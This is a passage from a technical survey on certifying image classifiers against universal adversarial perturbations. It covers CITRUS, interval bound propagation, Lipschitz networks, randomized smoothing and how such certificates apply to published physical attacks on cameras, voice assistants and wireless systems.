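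Part of the difficulty is the task itself, since seven layers are few for 1,000 classes. Even De Palma's adversarially trained teacher reaches only 40.30% clean accuracy on ImageNet, 6.9 points less than on TinyImageNet. Certified training also lowers clean accuracy more on ImageNet. At the same ε, the CC-DIST student is 3.4 points below its teacher on TinyImageNet and 12.1 points below on ImageNet. The training schedules differ between the datasets, which may account for some of the wider gap.

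The larger number of classes probably contributes, because one loose bound among 999 is enough to prevent certification of an image. ImageNet also has many similar classes, which a network may be able to tell apart only by the faint details that certified training suppresses.

Nobody appears to have published CITRUS results on ImageNet. If its accuracy fell from TinyImageNet to ImageNet in the same proportion as CC-DIST's, it would have about 23% clean and 13% certified universal accuracy. This is a guess based on a different method's results, but if it is even roughly right, paying for a month of training would make little sense.

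### Generated training data

More training data might recover some of the lost accuracy. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) added images from a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step, to the training sets of four kinds of Lipschitz network. For CIFAR-10, the diffusion model was trained only on the original training set.

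The table shows the best results with and without generated images at ε = 8/255. ℓ∞-dist Net, like SortNet, is a Lipschitz network designed for perturbations that change each pixel by at most a fixed amount. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy, without → with | Per-input certified accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SortNet | 53.38% → 54.75% | 39.72% → 41.78% |
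| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞-dist Net | 57.34% → 62.02% | 34.25% → 37.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | SortNet | 24.93% → 27.58% | 9.20% → 17.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞-dist Net | 25.99% → 27.73% | 9.36% → 10.47% |

SortNet's eight-point gain on CIFAR-100 was probably measured against a weak baseline. Altstidl and colleagues trained the network without dropout, a technique that reduces overfitting by switching off random neurons during training. On CIFAR-10, where they tried both, generated data added up to 5.3 points without dropout and at most 1.7 with it. Much of the CIFAR-100 gain may therefore come from the generated data making up for the missing dropout.

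Adding more generated images also soon stops helping. SortNet without dropout reached 41.76% on CIFAR-10 with one million generated images and 41.78% with ten million. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) reports that generated images improve certified robustness when mixed with real ones, but that training on generated images alone leads to overfitting and worse results. It suggests that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, so training can focus on a robust decision boundary instead of on hard examples.

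Extra data need not increase the compute per epoch. Altstidl and colleagues kept each CIFAR-10 epoch at 50,000 images, 70% of them generated. The additional compute comes from longer training, which brought further gains in many of their tests. CITRUS could use the same mixture without changing its loss.

It is less clear whether CITRUS would benefit from more images. Altstidl and colleagues found that extra data helps most when a network has a large generalisation gap, meaning that it is much more accurate on its training images than on new ones. Certified training with IBP restricts a network so strongly that it may have trouble fitting even the training images, especially at 8/255, and more images of the same kind can't fix that. Xu and Singh don't report training accuracy, but anyone with a trained CITRUS network could measure the gap in minutes before starting a longer run. The gap is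 probably smaller on ImageNet than on TinyImageNet, because ImageNet already has about 1,280 real training images per class, compared with 500 for TinyImageNet.

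## Which architectures can be certified?

Verifiers can compute valid bounds for residual networks and transformers, but the bounds for a large network are usually too loose to prove anything unless the network was trained to tighten them. Nearly all the results for CITRUS come from one plain seven-layer network. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier by adding noise to its inputs, works with any architecture and on full-size ImageNet images. But its certificates cover only very small changes per pixel and are no stronger when all images share one perturbation.

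### The network behind CITRUS

Xu and Singh ran most of their experiments on CNN7, a network also used in earlier work on certified training. It starts with five convolutional layers, in which each neuron depends on a 3 × 3 patch of the layer below. The first two layers have 64 filters each and the other three have 128, and the third halves the height and width. Next comes a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, and the last layer computes one score per class. For CIFAR-10, the network has about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million weights, 16.8 million of them in the first fully connected layer.

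CNN7 has no residual connections or attention. Xu and Singh define CITRUS for networks of linear layers and ReLUs and say it could be extended to other networks. Its two theorems wouldn't need to change, because they depend only on the number of misclassified inputs, not on how the network computes its scores. The training loss, however, needs an interval rule for every operation in the network. These rules are easy to write, but the intervals they produce may be too wide to be useful.

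### How intervals grow with width and depth

Before training, a network's weights have random signs, so when a neuron adds up n inputs, most of the terms cancel and the sum grows only as √n. IBP adds up absolute values, which can't cancel, so its interval grows as n.

For a layer with n inputs, the standard Kaiming initialisation draws weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2/n), which keeps the size of the signal steady from layer to layer. The average absolute value of these weights is √(2/π) × √(2/n), or about 1.13/√n. The layer therefore multiplies the width of the intervals by about 1.13√n.

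The ReLU then halves the width on average. For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so after a ReLU, the widths of an interval and its mirror image add up to the original width. Random weights are as likely to produce an interval as its mirror image, so the average width after the ReLU is half the original. The layer and its ReLU together multiply the width by about 0.56√n.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, measured this factor on CIFAR-10 for a seven-layer network with the same layer sizes as CNN7. The table also includes their own method and Xavier initialisation, which earlier certified training used. The last row gives the product of the factors for all six layers that have a ReLU.

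| Layer | Inputs per neuron | Kaiming | Xavier | IBP initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 2.93 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| 2 and 3 | 576 | 13.54 each | 6.00 each | 1.00 each |
| 4 and 5 | 1,152 | 19.15 each | 8.48 each | 1.00 each |
| 6 | 32,768 | 102.13 | 45.25 | 1.00 |
| All six | | about 20 million | about 150,000 | about 1 |

With Xavier initialisation, a pixel interval of half-width 8/255 would grow to a half-width of about 4,800 after the last ReLU. The interval grows by a larger factor in wider layers, and deeper networks multiply more of these factors.

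Some of this growth could reflect real sensitivity to perturbations. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) isolates the error of IBP with a measure called tightness, the width of the smallest correct interval divided by the width of the IBP interval. Tightness is 1 when IBP is exact. In a network of two linear layers with no ReLU, the exact half-width is |W₂W₁|ε, and IBP gives |W₂||W₁|ε. The exact formula multiplies the weights before taking absolute values, so terms with opposite signs can cancel.

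With random weights and k hidden neurons, the tightness ratio is roughly √(π/(2k)), or 0.125 when k = 100. Adding another layer of the same size multiplies the ratio by 0.125 again, to 0.016. Mao and colleagues prove that in linear networks at initialisation, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

Training with IBP reverses much of this, in some cases until IBP is almost exact. Mao and colleagues found that greater width improved the best certified accuracy of trained networks, but greater depth did not. Their theory suggests that width helps by relaxing a constraint on the signs of the network's coefficients. If a linear network computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ through a hidden layer in which every weight is nonzero, IBP can't be exact for both outputs, because their four coefficients include an odd number of minus signs. In an exact network of this kind with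 d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely, or 19 of 100 when d = 10. A wide layer can avoid this constraint by using separate hidden neurons for each output and setting the other weights to zero.

Mao and colleagues also found that the gain in tightness depends mainly on the size of the boxes used in training and much less on the ε the network is meant to withstand. CITRUS uses much smaller boxes at ε = 2/255 than at 8/255, so its networks for 2/255 probably have looser IBP bounds and depend more on a precise verifier, as small-box SABR networks do.

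### An initialisation that stops the growth

IBP initialisation, the method in the last column of the table, draws the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. The average absolute weight is then 2/n. Summing the inputs doubles the interval width and the ReLU halves it again, so the width stays the same whatever the size of the layer.

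Shrinking the initial weights doesn't make an untrained network easier to certify. In a ReLU network without offsets, dividing one layer's weights by 102 divides the intervals, scores and margins by 102, so the ratio of interval width to margin stays the same. But it does lower the initial IBP loss, which is in the thousands if the intervals are thousands of units wide. Training that starts with such a large loss can diverge or get stuck. Earlier methods avoided this with a long warm-up that raised ε slowly from zero. One of them trained for 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, including 900 of warm-up.

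Shi and colleagues also added batch normalisation to every layer. It shifts and rescales each neuron's input using averages computed from unperturbed images. Without it, IBP training leaves too many ReLUs always off, which tightens the bounds but makes those neurons useless for classification.

Batch normalisation also undoes part of the effect of IBP initialisation by scaling the shrunken signals back up. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this, but show that some of the benefit remains. In the first epoch on CIFAR-10, the logarithm of the total interval growth was 11.56 with IBP initialisation and 16.29 without it. By the fourth epoch the gap had narrowed, with values of 11.24 and 11.90.

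The full method, which also penalises wide intervals and unbalanced ReLUs during warm-up, certified 34.97% of CIFAR-10 images against per-input perturbations of 8/255 after 160 epochs. It reduced the total computation for training by a factor of 20 to 60 compared with earlier methods on the same architecture. Xu and Singh adopted the initialisation and the penalty for CITRUS. The choice of initialisation has much less effect on final accuracy than on the width of the first intervals. Plain IBP training had an error of 67.01% with Xavier and 68.07% with Kaiming, although Kaiming's intervals start more than 100 times as wide.

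### Larger networks without certified training

Zeng and colleagues used their relational verifier to compare networks of different sizes on MNIST. Conv-small and Conv-4-layer both have four layers and differ only in padding, which gives Conv-4-layer a larger hidden layer. Conv-big has seven layers. The table shows certified accuracy under a shared perturbation, and the weight counts are calculated from the published layer sizes.

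| Training | ε | Conv-small, 89,000 weights | Conv-4-layer, 166,000 weights | Conv-big, 2.0 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 4/255 | 95.00% | 95.33% | 45.33% |
| standard | 6/255 | 86.33% | 78.67% | 8.67% |
| standard | 8/255 | 63.33% | 52.00% | 0% |
| adversarial at 32/255 | 16/255 | 95.33% | 97.00% | 70.67% |
| adversarial at 32/255 | 32/255 | 44.33% | 67.00% | 0% |

Conv-big has the lowest certified accuracy in every row. With adversarial training at 32/255, the slightly larger Conv-4-layer does better than Conv-small. Zeng and colleagues suggest that extra capacity helps a network learn to be robust until looser bounds outweigh the benefit. Their residual networks on CIFAR-10 may show the same trade-off. At 1/255, ResNet-4B had higher certified accuracy than the smaller ResNet-2B (54.67% versus 46.33%), but at 3/255 it had 0% and ResNet-2B had 33.00%.

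The smaller differences may be due to chance. Le and Cao found that certified accuracy varied widely between random seeds in ordinarily trained networks, so a different seed could reverse the 11-point gap between Conv-small and Conv-4-layer at 8/255. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Conv-big, which trails by 50 points at 4/255 and by large margins in every other row.

Network size matters far less when training tightens the bounds. On MNIST, CNN7 has nearly seven times as many weights as Conv-big, but when trained with CITRUS it keeps about 96% certified universal accuracy against perturbations of up to 76.5 grey levels.

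Zeng and colleagues also trained one architecture, ResNet-4B, in six ways and certified the networks against shared perturbations of 16/255. The result was 0.33% for ordinary training, 24% to 31% for four kinds of adversarial training, and 95.66% for IBP training. Three universal attacks left all six networks with more than 98% accuracy. At 80/255, only the IBP network had any certified accuracy, 40.67%, although three of the adversarially trained networks did slightly better than it under the strongest attack. (The paper labels these results CIFAR-10, but clean accuracies of 96% to 99% suggest MNIST.)

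### What interval-certifiable networks can compute

Certified training might fail on hard datasets because no accurate network has tight intervals. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, rule this out in principle. For any continuous function on a bounded region (one that includes its boundary) and any error δ above zero, they construct a ReLU network for which IBP is almost exact. On every box in the region, the limits that IBP computes lie within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum. (This δ is an error, not a perturbation.)

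So if a complete verifier can prove an existing network robust, there is another network, about as accurate, that IBP alone can certify. IBP can give different bounds for networks that compute the same function. Baader and colleagues give two networks for a function that falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, IBP returns the exact range, 0 to 1, for one network and a wider range, 0 to 1.5, for the other.

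The construction is far too large to use on images. It cuts the function into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps on a grid. With only three grid points per pixel value, a grid for CIFAR-10 images would have 3³⁰⁷² points, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶. A single bump needs 18,431 ReLUs. Baader and colleagues leave open how large such networks must be and whether ordinary training can find them.

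IBP cannot give exact intervals even for some very simple functions, such as |x|. Take any ReLU network that computes |x|, and let x range from −a to b, with a and b very small. Any ReLU whose input is nonzero at x = 0 acts as a linear function, because its input keeps the same sign over this range. For every other ReLU, the input interval contains 0, so IBP leaves the upper limit unchanged and sets the lower limit to 0. The network's final upper limit is therefore a multiple of a plus a multiple of b. This limit must be at least t when x ranges from 0 to t, and also when x ranges from −t to 0, so it is at least 2t when x ranges from −t to t, although |x| never exceeds t there. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem allows an error of δ and the unavoidable error here is only t.

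Linear bounds don't have this problem with |x|. If we write |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the upper lines of the two ReLUs add up to exactly t. But linear bounds can be loose for other functions, such as the larger of x and y, which equals y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2, so the bound is (x + y + 1)/2. At x = y = 1 this is 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

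The theorem also concerns one input box at a time, so it doesn't cover perturbations shared across inputs. Even exact intervals can be too weak for these, as in the sign classifier example.

### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. IBP adds the widths of their intervals, so if the two are equally wide, the result is twice as wide. Without a correction, ten such connections would multiply the width by 1,024. Shi and colleagues correct this at initialisation by halving the weights that follow each connection.

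IBP misses the cancellation in a residual block even when the layer's weights are halved. Suppose the layer computes −x/2 and the skip connection adds x. The sum is x/2, so its interval should be half as wide as that of x, but IBP adds the widths of the two terms and gets an interval 1.5 times as wide. Linear bounds in δ are exact here because they express both terms using the same input, which lets the terms cancel. Residual networks therefore suit a verifier based on linear bounds much better than they suit IBP training.

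### Attention and softmax

A vision transformer cuts each image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. To find the weights, it multiplies numbers computed from one token (the query) by numbers computed from another (the key), adds up the products, and divides the sum by the square root of the number of products. A softmax then turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

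CNN7 multiplies perturbed values only by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies values that both depend on the image, so a perturbation can change both factors. Suppose queries and keys have 64 entries, all equal to 1, and each entry can change by up to 0.1. Each product then lies between 0.81 and 1.21, and the attention score, which is the sum of the products divided by 8, lies between 6.48 and 9.68 instead of equalling 8. If two tokens both have this range of scores, each has a weight of 0.5 without perturbation, but IBP allows any weight from 0.04 to 0.96.

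Softmax adds its own error because IBP doesn't use the fact that the weights add to 1. With 196 patches whose scores are equal and can each move up or down by 1, IBP puts every weight between 0.0007 and 0.0365. If the layer averages values that are all 1, the result must be 1, but the intervals allow anything from 0.14 to 7.2.

Linear bounds can handle products too. If x is at least l₁ and y is at least l₂, then (x − l₁)(y − l₂) can't be negative, which gives

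xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂

The right-hand side is linear in x and y, so a verifier can turn it into a linear function of δ. The gap between the two sides can be as large as the width of x times the width of y. If both widths are proportional to ε, doubling ε quadruples the largest gap. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, is also harder to bound than batch normalisation, because it divides by a spread computed from the perturbed values instead of a fixed number.

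### What verifiers handled in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how current tools were compared. A verifier scores 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. The time limits of all the problems in a benchmark can total at most six hours.

α,β-CROWN won, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. Its developers state that its bounds cover convolutional, residual and recurrent networks, transformers, and functions such as tanh and max pooling. They entered every benchmark. The benchmark names include vggnet16_2022, tinyimagenet_2024 and vit_2023, the last of which refers to vision transformers. Entering a benchmark only requires a tool to read the network and attempt a proof, so this doesn't show how often the proofs succeed.

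α,β-CROWN computes its linear bounds with auto_LiRPA, the library that Zeng and colleagues used. Their mixed-integer program needs only one linear bound in δ for each image and wrong class, and it makes no difference what kind of network the bound comes from. It should therefore work for a transformer without changes, but the certified accuracy could easily be zero. Zeng and colleagues name networks of ImageNet scale as an open problem, partly because computing the linear bounds takes so much time.

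The competition also introduced a new version of VNN-LIB, the language in which users state what a tool should prove. Unlike the old version, it can describe properties that apply one network several times, so users can now ask directly whether any single δ makes a network misclassify five given images. With older tools, users can get the same effect by building a larger network that takes δ as its only input, contains the five images as constants, and outputs all their margins.

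### Lipschitz networks

A Lipschitz network avoids growing intervals by limiting how fast each layer's output can change. If no layer's output changes faster than its input, the whole network's output doesn't either, however deep the network is.

An ℓ∞-dist Net replaces each neuron's weighted sum with a distance, the largest difference between the neuron's inputs and its stored weights. If every input changes by at most ε, so does the output. This bound holds through every layer, so each class score can change by at most ε and the margin between two scores by at most 2ε. A margin above 2ε therefore certifies the image. A network with this limit can't respond sharply to small details, which may be one reason SortNet, a related design, does well on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but falls behind the best IBP-based methods on downscaled ImageNet.

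Many other Lipschitz networks limit the Euclidean length (l2 norm) of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A layer can meet this limit by multiplying its input by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. If the full list of scores can't change by more than the input does, a margin m certifies every perturbation shorter than m/√2.

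According to Baader and colleagues, earlier work proved that Lipschitz networks with a suitable activation function can approximate any function that obeys the same limit on how fast its output changes. Like their own theorem for IBP, this result doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box, so its architecture doesn't matter. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, set out the guarantee. Let σ be the standard deviation of normally distributed noise, and let p be a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. No perturbation shorter than

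R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

The certificate is probabilistic because p has to be estimated from samples. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same class, then with 99.9% confidence p is at least 0.99993 and R is 3.81σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at this confidence, and most images will have a smaller one.

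Every per-input certificate is also valid against universal perturbations, but an l2 radius converts to a very small l∞ radius. If each of d pixel values changes by ε, the perturbation has l2 length ε√d, so an l2 radius R only covers changes of up to R/√d in every pixel value. The table applies this conversion to a radius of 36/255, a common benchmark value, and to the largest radius certifiable with 100,000 samples at σ = 0.5.

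| Images | Pixel values | Guaranteed ε from an l2 radius of 36/255 | Largest ε at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 1.29/255 | 17.3/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.65/255 | 8.8/255 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 0.32/255 | 4.4/255 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.09/255 | 1.3/255 |

A CIFAR-10 certificate at 36/255 covers less than a third of the smaller of the two perturbation sizes on which Xu and Singh tested CITRUS. On full-size ImageNet, even a unanimous vote at σ = 0.5 certifies a perturbation size well below the 10 grey levels used in the first universal attacks. More noise would increase the certified radius, but σ = 0.5 is already about 128 grey levels per pixel, and the network has to recognise the image through that noise.

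l2 certificates look small even against universal attacks measured in Euclidean length. A radius of 36/255 is a length of 36 grey levels, while the universal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested on CaffeNet had a length of 2,000. A shorter one might also work, so the gap between provable and harmful lengths could be smaller than these figures suggest.

Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. Hong and colleagues list one distribution, with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), whose l∞ radius is λ ln(1/(2(1 − p))). This formula has no √d, but the typical size of the noise is dλ, so λ has to shrink as the number of pixels grows. For CIFAR-10, with unanimous votes and the same noise per pixel as in the table, the radius is 0.64/255, compared with 8.8/255 for normal noise. Shi and colleagues cite several proofs that smoothing has fundamental limits under the l∞ bound.

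Hong and colleagues' own method, UCAN, uses different amounts of noise for different pixels. With noise σᵢ on pixel value i, the largest certified ε is

Φ⁻¹(p) / √(Σᵢ 1/σᵢ²)

Giving half of the pixel values σ = 0.25 and the rest σ = 1 is equivalent to using uniform noise of σ = 0.34, because the values with less noise have more weight. The method can help if heavy noise on many pixels doesn't lower p. Hong and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 182.6% higher than earlier smoothing methods at large radii, which is a relative gain, such as a rise from 10% to about 28%.

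### What a radius leaves out

Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing usually report only a radius for each image, within which the answer can't change. The radius doesn't show which directions are dangerous beyond it, so if ten images have radii below ε, the radii alone can't rule out a single perturbation δ that fools all ten. The certified accuracy against a shared perturbation is therefore the same as against per-input ones.

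In the sign classifier example, both inputs have a radius of 0.5 and the attacker has ε = 1, so neither input gets a certificate. The radii would be the same if both inputs were positive, but then one δ could fool both. A relational verifier can tell the two cases apart because it keeps the slopes of the margins.

Applying smoothing to a group of images at once doesn't help either. Suppose a shared perturbation has length σ, and the classifier is correct on 99% of the noisy copies of one image and 51% of another's. Applied to each image separately, the smoothing guarantee is that at least 90.8% and 16.5% of the copies are still classified correctly after the perturbation, an average of about 54%. Applied to the pooled rate of 75%, it guarantees only 37%. The guaranteed share is a convex function of the original share, so pooling can never give a better bound than averaging the separate bounds.

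Certified radii can still reduce a relational verifier's work. Like RACoon, the verifier can first set aside the images that are safe on their own, here those with an l∞ radius above ε. For the remaining images, if the network is Lipschitz, linear bounds in δ could then account for the perturbation being shared across images, which the separate radii don't capture. This second step is harder for smoothed classifiers, because they predict by a vote over thousands of noisy copies of each image, and a linear bound would have to cover them all.

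## What is the guarantee worth in a deployed system?

A universal certificate is useful against an attacker who can't see an input in time to tailor a perturbation to it. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on cameras, a voice assistant and wireless systems. But the perturbations in these attacks vary from one input to the next, and some are far larger than ε, so the certificate in its current form doesn't cover them. It also weakens quickly if the attacker can choose among several perturbations.

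### Attacks prepared in advance

Xu and Singh argue that attackers often can't compute and apply a new perturbation for each input in real time. Both co-authored an earlier paper on such a case, *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems* (Liu et al., 2023), which attacked neural networks that process radio signals from phones and similar devices. The attacker doesn't know the network's input because they don't know how a phone's signal changes on its way to the base station. Liu and colleagues therefore computed one perturbation for the whole range of likely signals, limited its l∞ size, and transmitted it from a single antenna.

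One of the networks locates a device indoors, with a median error of 1.04 metres. The attack raised that error by an average of 71 cm, while random noise raised it by 2 cm. The other network predicts the channel from the base station to the phone, and its predictions had a median signal-to-noise ratio of 17.8 dB. The attack lowered that ratio by 4.1 dB, but random noise alone lowered it by 2.1 dB, so the design of the perturbation mattered less there.

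Research on such attacks has continued. *Magmaw* generates universal perturbations for any multimodal signal on a wireless channel. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) uses universal perturbations in practical attacks on networks that identify radio devices by their signals.

An attacker also can't know exactly when or how someone will say "Alexa", the word that wakes Amazon's voice assistant. In *Adversarial Music*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) built their own copy of the wake-word detector from Amazon's publications. They adjusted the pitch and volume of the notes in a guitar-like tune until the copy missed the word. When they played the tune from a laptop, the detection rate of a real Amazon Echo fell from 92% to 10%. Other music at the same volume had almost no effect.

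The main result is a fall in the F1 score, which combines missed words and false alarms, from 92.5% to 11.0%. The detection rate is easier to trust, because the precision used to calculate the F1 score implies about eight false alarms for every correct detection, yet the paper describes false alarms as relatively uncommon.

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, attacked a camera by printing six small dots on transparent film and sticking it over the lens. The dots appear in the picture as faint blurs that a viewer could mistake for dust. Each sticker targets one kind of object, for example to make the network classify keyboards as computer mice. The researchers tested five such pairs of object and wrong answer on 1,000 video frames each, against a ResNet-50 network whose weights they knew. The network gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 43% to 61% of the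 frames, and the right answer in 27% on average. They give no results for the same objects without a sticker, so unusual camera angles may explain some of the errors. But angles alone are unlikely to produce the attacker's chosen answer so often.

### Does the same δ reach every input?

The certificate assumes that the network receives x + δ with exactly the same δ every time. None of the three attacks fits this assumption.

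A dot on a lens blends with the scene behind it. If the dot has brightness γ and opacity α, a pixel of brightness x becomes (1 − α)x + αγ, which is a change of

α(γ − x)

The change therefore depends on the image. At an opacity of 0.3, which Li, Schmidt and Kolter use in one illustration, a dark dot with γ = 40 lowers a bright pixel of 240 by 60 grey levels, but a darker pixel of 60 by only 6. The 60-level change is more than seven times the largest ε at which Xu and Singh tested CITRUS on CIFAR-10.

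An audio attack depends on the room and on timing. Walls reflect the music before it reaches the microphone, and when Li, Qu and colleagues designed the tune without simulating these reflections, the attack stopped working. The Echo responded to none of the commands when the tune started one second before the wake word, but to all of them when it started one second after. The tune could also be as loud as the speaker's voice, about 70 decibels, which is not a small perturbation. At 40 decibels, where the sound pressure is about 3% of the voice's, the Echo still missed at least half of the commands.

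In the wireless attack, the attacker's clock doesn't match the receiver's. A radio sample has two components, and the mismatch rotates them by an unpredictable angle. If both components of the perturbation equal ε, a 45° rotation turns them into √2 ε and 0, which would break a limit of ε on each component. Because the angle is unpredictable, Liu and colleagues chose perturbations that do damage at any angle.

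Even small variation takes an attack outside a universal certificate, because the verifier has only considered identical changes. A per-input certificate still holds as long as the total change stays within ε. But a relational verifier could allow for some variation. Suppose image i receives δ + eᵢ, where δ is the same for all images and no entry of eᵢ exceeds η. If the linear bounds from Zeng and colleagues' verifier are valid for changes of up to ε + η, then

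margin ≥ aᵢⱼ · δ + bᵢⱼ − η‖aᵢⱼ‖₁

The last term is the most damage the varying part can do. The verifier only has to subtract it from each bound before solving the same mixed-integer program. Setting η = 0 gives universal certification, and setting ε = 0 gives per-input certification for changes of size η.

In the sign classifier example, the extra variation lowers the sum of the two margins from 1 to 1 − 2η at worst. The attacker therefore still can't cause both errors, and the guarantee of 50% accuracy holds, as long as η is below 0.5. On real networks, the reduction depends on the slopes aᵢⱼ, which have one entry per pixel and can add up to a large number.

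This doesn't help with stickers, where the variation is as large as the perturbation. A better description would use the dots' colours, γ, as the shared variables, since the blended pixel is a linear function of γ when the position and opacity are fixed. Position is harder to handle. Li, Schmidt and Kolter searched a 45 × 45 grid, which allows about 10¹⁷ ways to place six dots. A verifier couldn't check these one by one and would have to bound many positions at once.

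### Patches, triggers and other kinds of change

A patch replaces part of the image, so it can change a pixel by up to 255 grey levels. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) applies plain black or white stickers to traffic signs, using the same design on different signs. A certificate for ε = 8/255 doesn't limit the errors such stickers can cause, however few pixels they cover.

Backdoor triggers are patterns that a network has learned to respond to because someone tampered with its training. If the trigger is a faint pattern within ε that the attacker adds to every image, the certificate covers it like any other δ, because the proof applies to the final weights however they were trained. A bright square in the corner of the image is outside the box, so a network with an excellent certificate could still respond to such a trigger every time.

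*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2026) presents CURE, a framework for training one network against both l∞ and l2 perturbations. For each image, CURE computes an IBP loss over a SABR-style box for each kind of perturbation and trains on the larger loss. It also penalises differences between the two sets of bounds, so that improving one is less likely to damage the other. A version called CURE-Finetune starts from a network that already has l∞ training and needs only a fifth as many epochs.

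The table gives per-input certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limits are 8/255 for l∞, 0.5 for l2 and 1.0 for l1 (the sum of all the changes), with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last column counts only images certified for all three.

| Training | Clean accuracy | l∞ | l2 | l1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only (SABR) | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| l2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
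| CURE from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

A certificate for one norm guarantees little about the others. Training for l∞ alone leaves almost nothing certified against l1 changes, which can be large only on a few pixels. Training from scratch with CURE raises the combined certified accuracy from 3.5% to 26.3%, while clean and l∞ certified accuracy each fall by only about two points. Fine-tuning raises the combined figure by another three points but lowers clean accuracy much more.

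The benefit for patches is small. On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues tested patches of 2 × 2 pixels (0.4% of the image). Networks trained against a single norm had no certified accuracy, and the best version of CURE reached 16.0%. On MNIST, the best result was 77.4%, compared with 68.9% for l∞ training. CURE also helped somewhat with geometric changes such as rotation, shearing and scaling. Its best version averaged 34.9% certified accuracy over three sets of these changes on CIFAR-10, compared with 28.1% for l∞ training.

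All of these are per-input certificates, so they also hold when the same perturbation is applied to every input. Jiang and colleagues don't claim "universal certified robustness", by which they mean robustness to every type of perturbation, not to one perturbation on every image. CITRUS could use the same idea by attacking the other images in a batch under both norms, and Xu and Singh note that it extends to norms other than l∞.

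Certification is much less developed for vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and usually answer in words. A universal perturbation for such a model could be one change to the image that works for many prompts, as well as one that works for many images. Verifiers bound the margins between a fixed set of classes, but free-form answers have no such set, so someone would first have to define which answers count as errors. Model size is also an obstacle. Jiang and colleagues applied CURE to BERT, a language model far smaller than today's vision-language models, and reported that full certification was infeasible. They measured accuracy under attack instead, and even the best network had an accuracy of only 28.4% under one text attack and 17.6% under another.

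### A limit on the share of errors

Even when an attack fits the assumptions, a certified universal accuracy of 95% allows errors on up to 5% of the test images, and these may all be of the same kind.

This matters because an attacker may care about only one kind of object, as with the camera stickers. If street signs make up 5% of the images, a single δ could make the network misread every one of them without breaking the limit. On CIFAR-10, where each of the ten classes has 1,000 test images, CITRUS's certified accuracy of 39.88% at 8/255 would allow one δ to make the network misclassify every image in six classes. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the limit is 159 errors in 10,000 images, so one δ could cause errors on at most about 18% of the images of any one digit.

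Certifying each class separately would give a more useful limit, because someone who relies on the model to recognize street signs needs the figure for street signs. The verifier would form its groups of five from images of the same class and report ten averages instead of one. Theorem 3, which extends the results for small groups to a whole test set, applies to each class without change. The averages would probably be lower than for mixed groups, since one δ can often fool similar images together.

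### An attacker with several perturbations

An attacker who can't compute a new perturbation for each input might still prepare several in advance and use whichever works best. Let c be the certified universal accuracy. Each perturbation can cause errors on a share of at most 1 − c of the inputs. If the attacker holds m perturbations, the errors they can cause between them cover a share of at most m(1 − c), so the guaranteed accuracy is

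1 − m(1 − c)

At c = 95%, ten perturbations could cause errors on half of the inputs. At CITRUS's 39.88%, two are enough to leave no guarantee, because 2 × 60.12% is more than 100%. CITRUS's 66.98% at 2/255 falls to 34% for two perturbations and 1% for three.

These worst cases arise when each perturbation fools a different set of inputs, as in the sign classifier example. There, an attacker who has both δ = −1 and δ = +1 can fool every input, which lowers the worst-case accuracy from 1/2 to 0.

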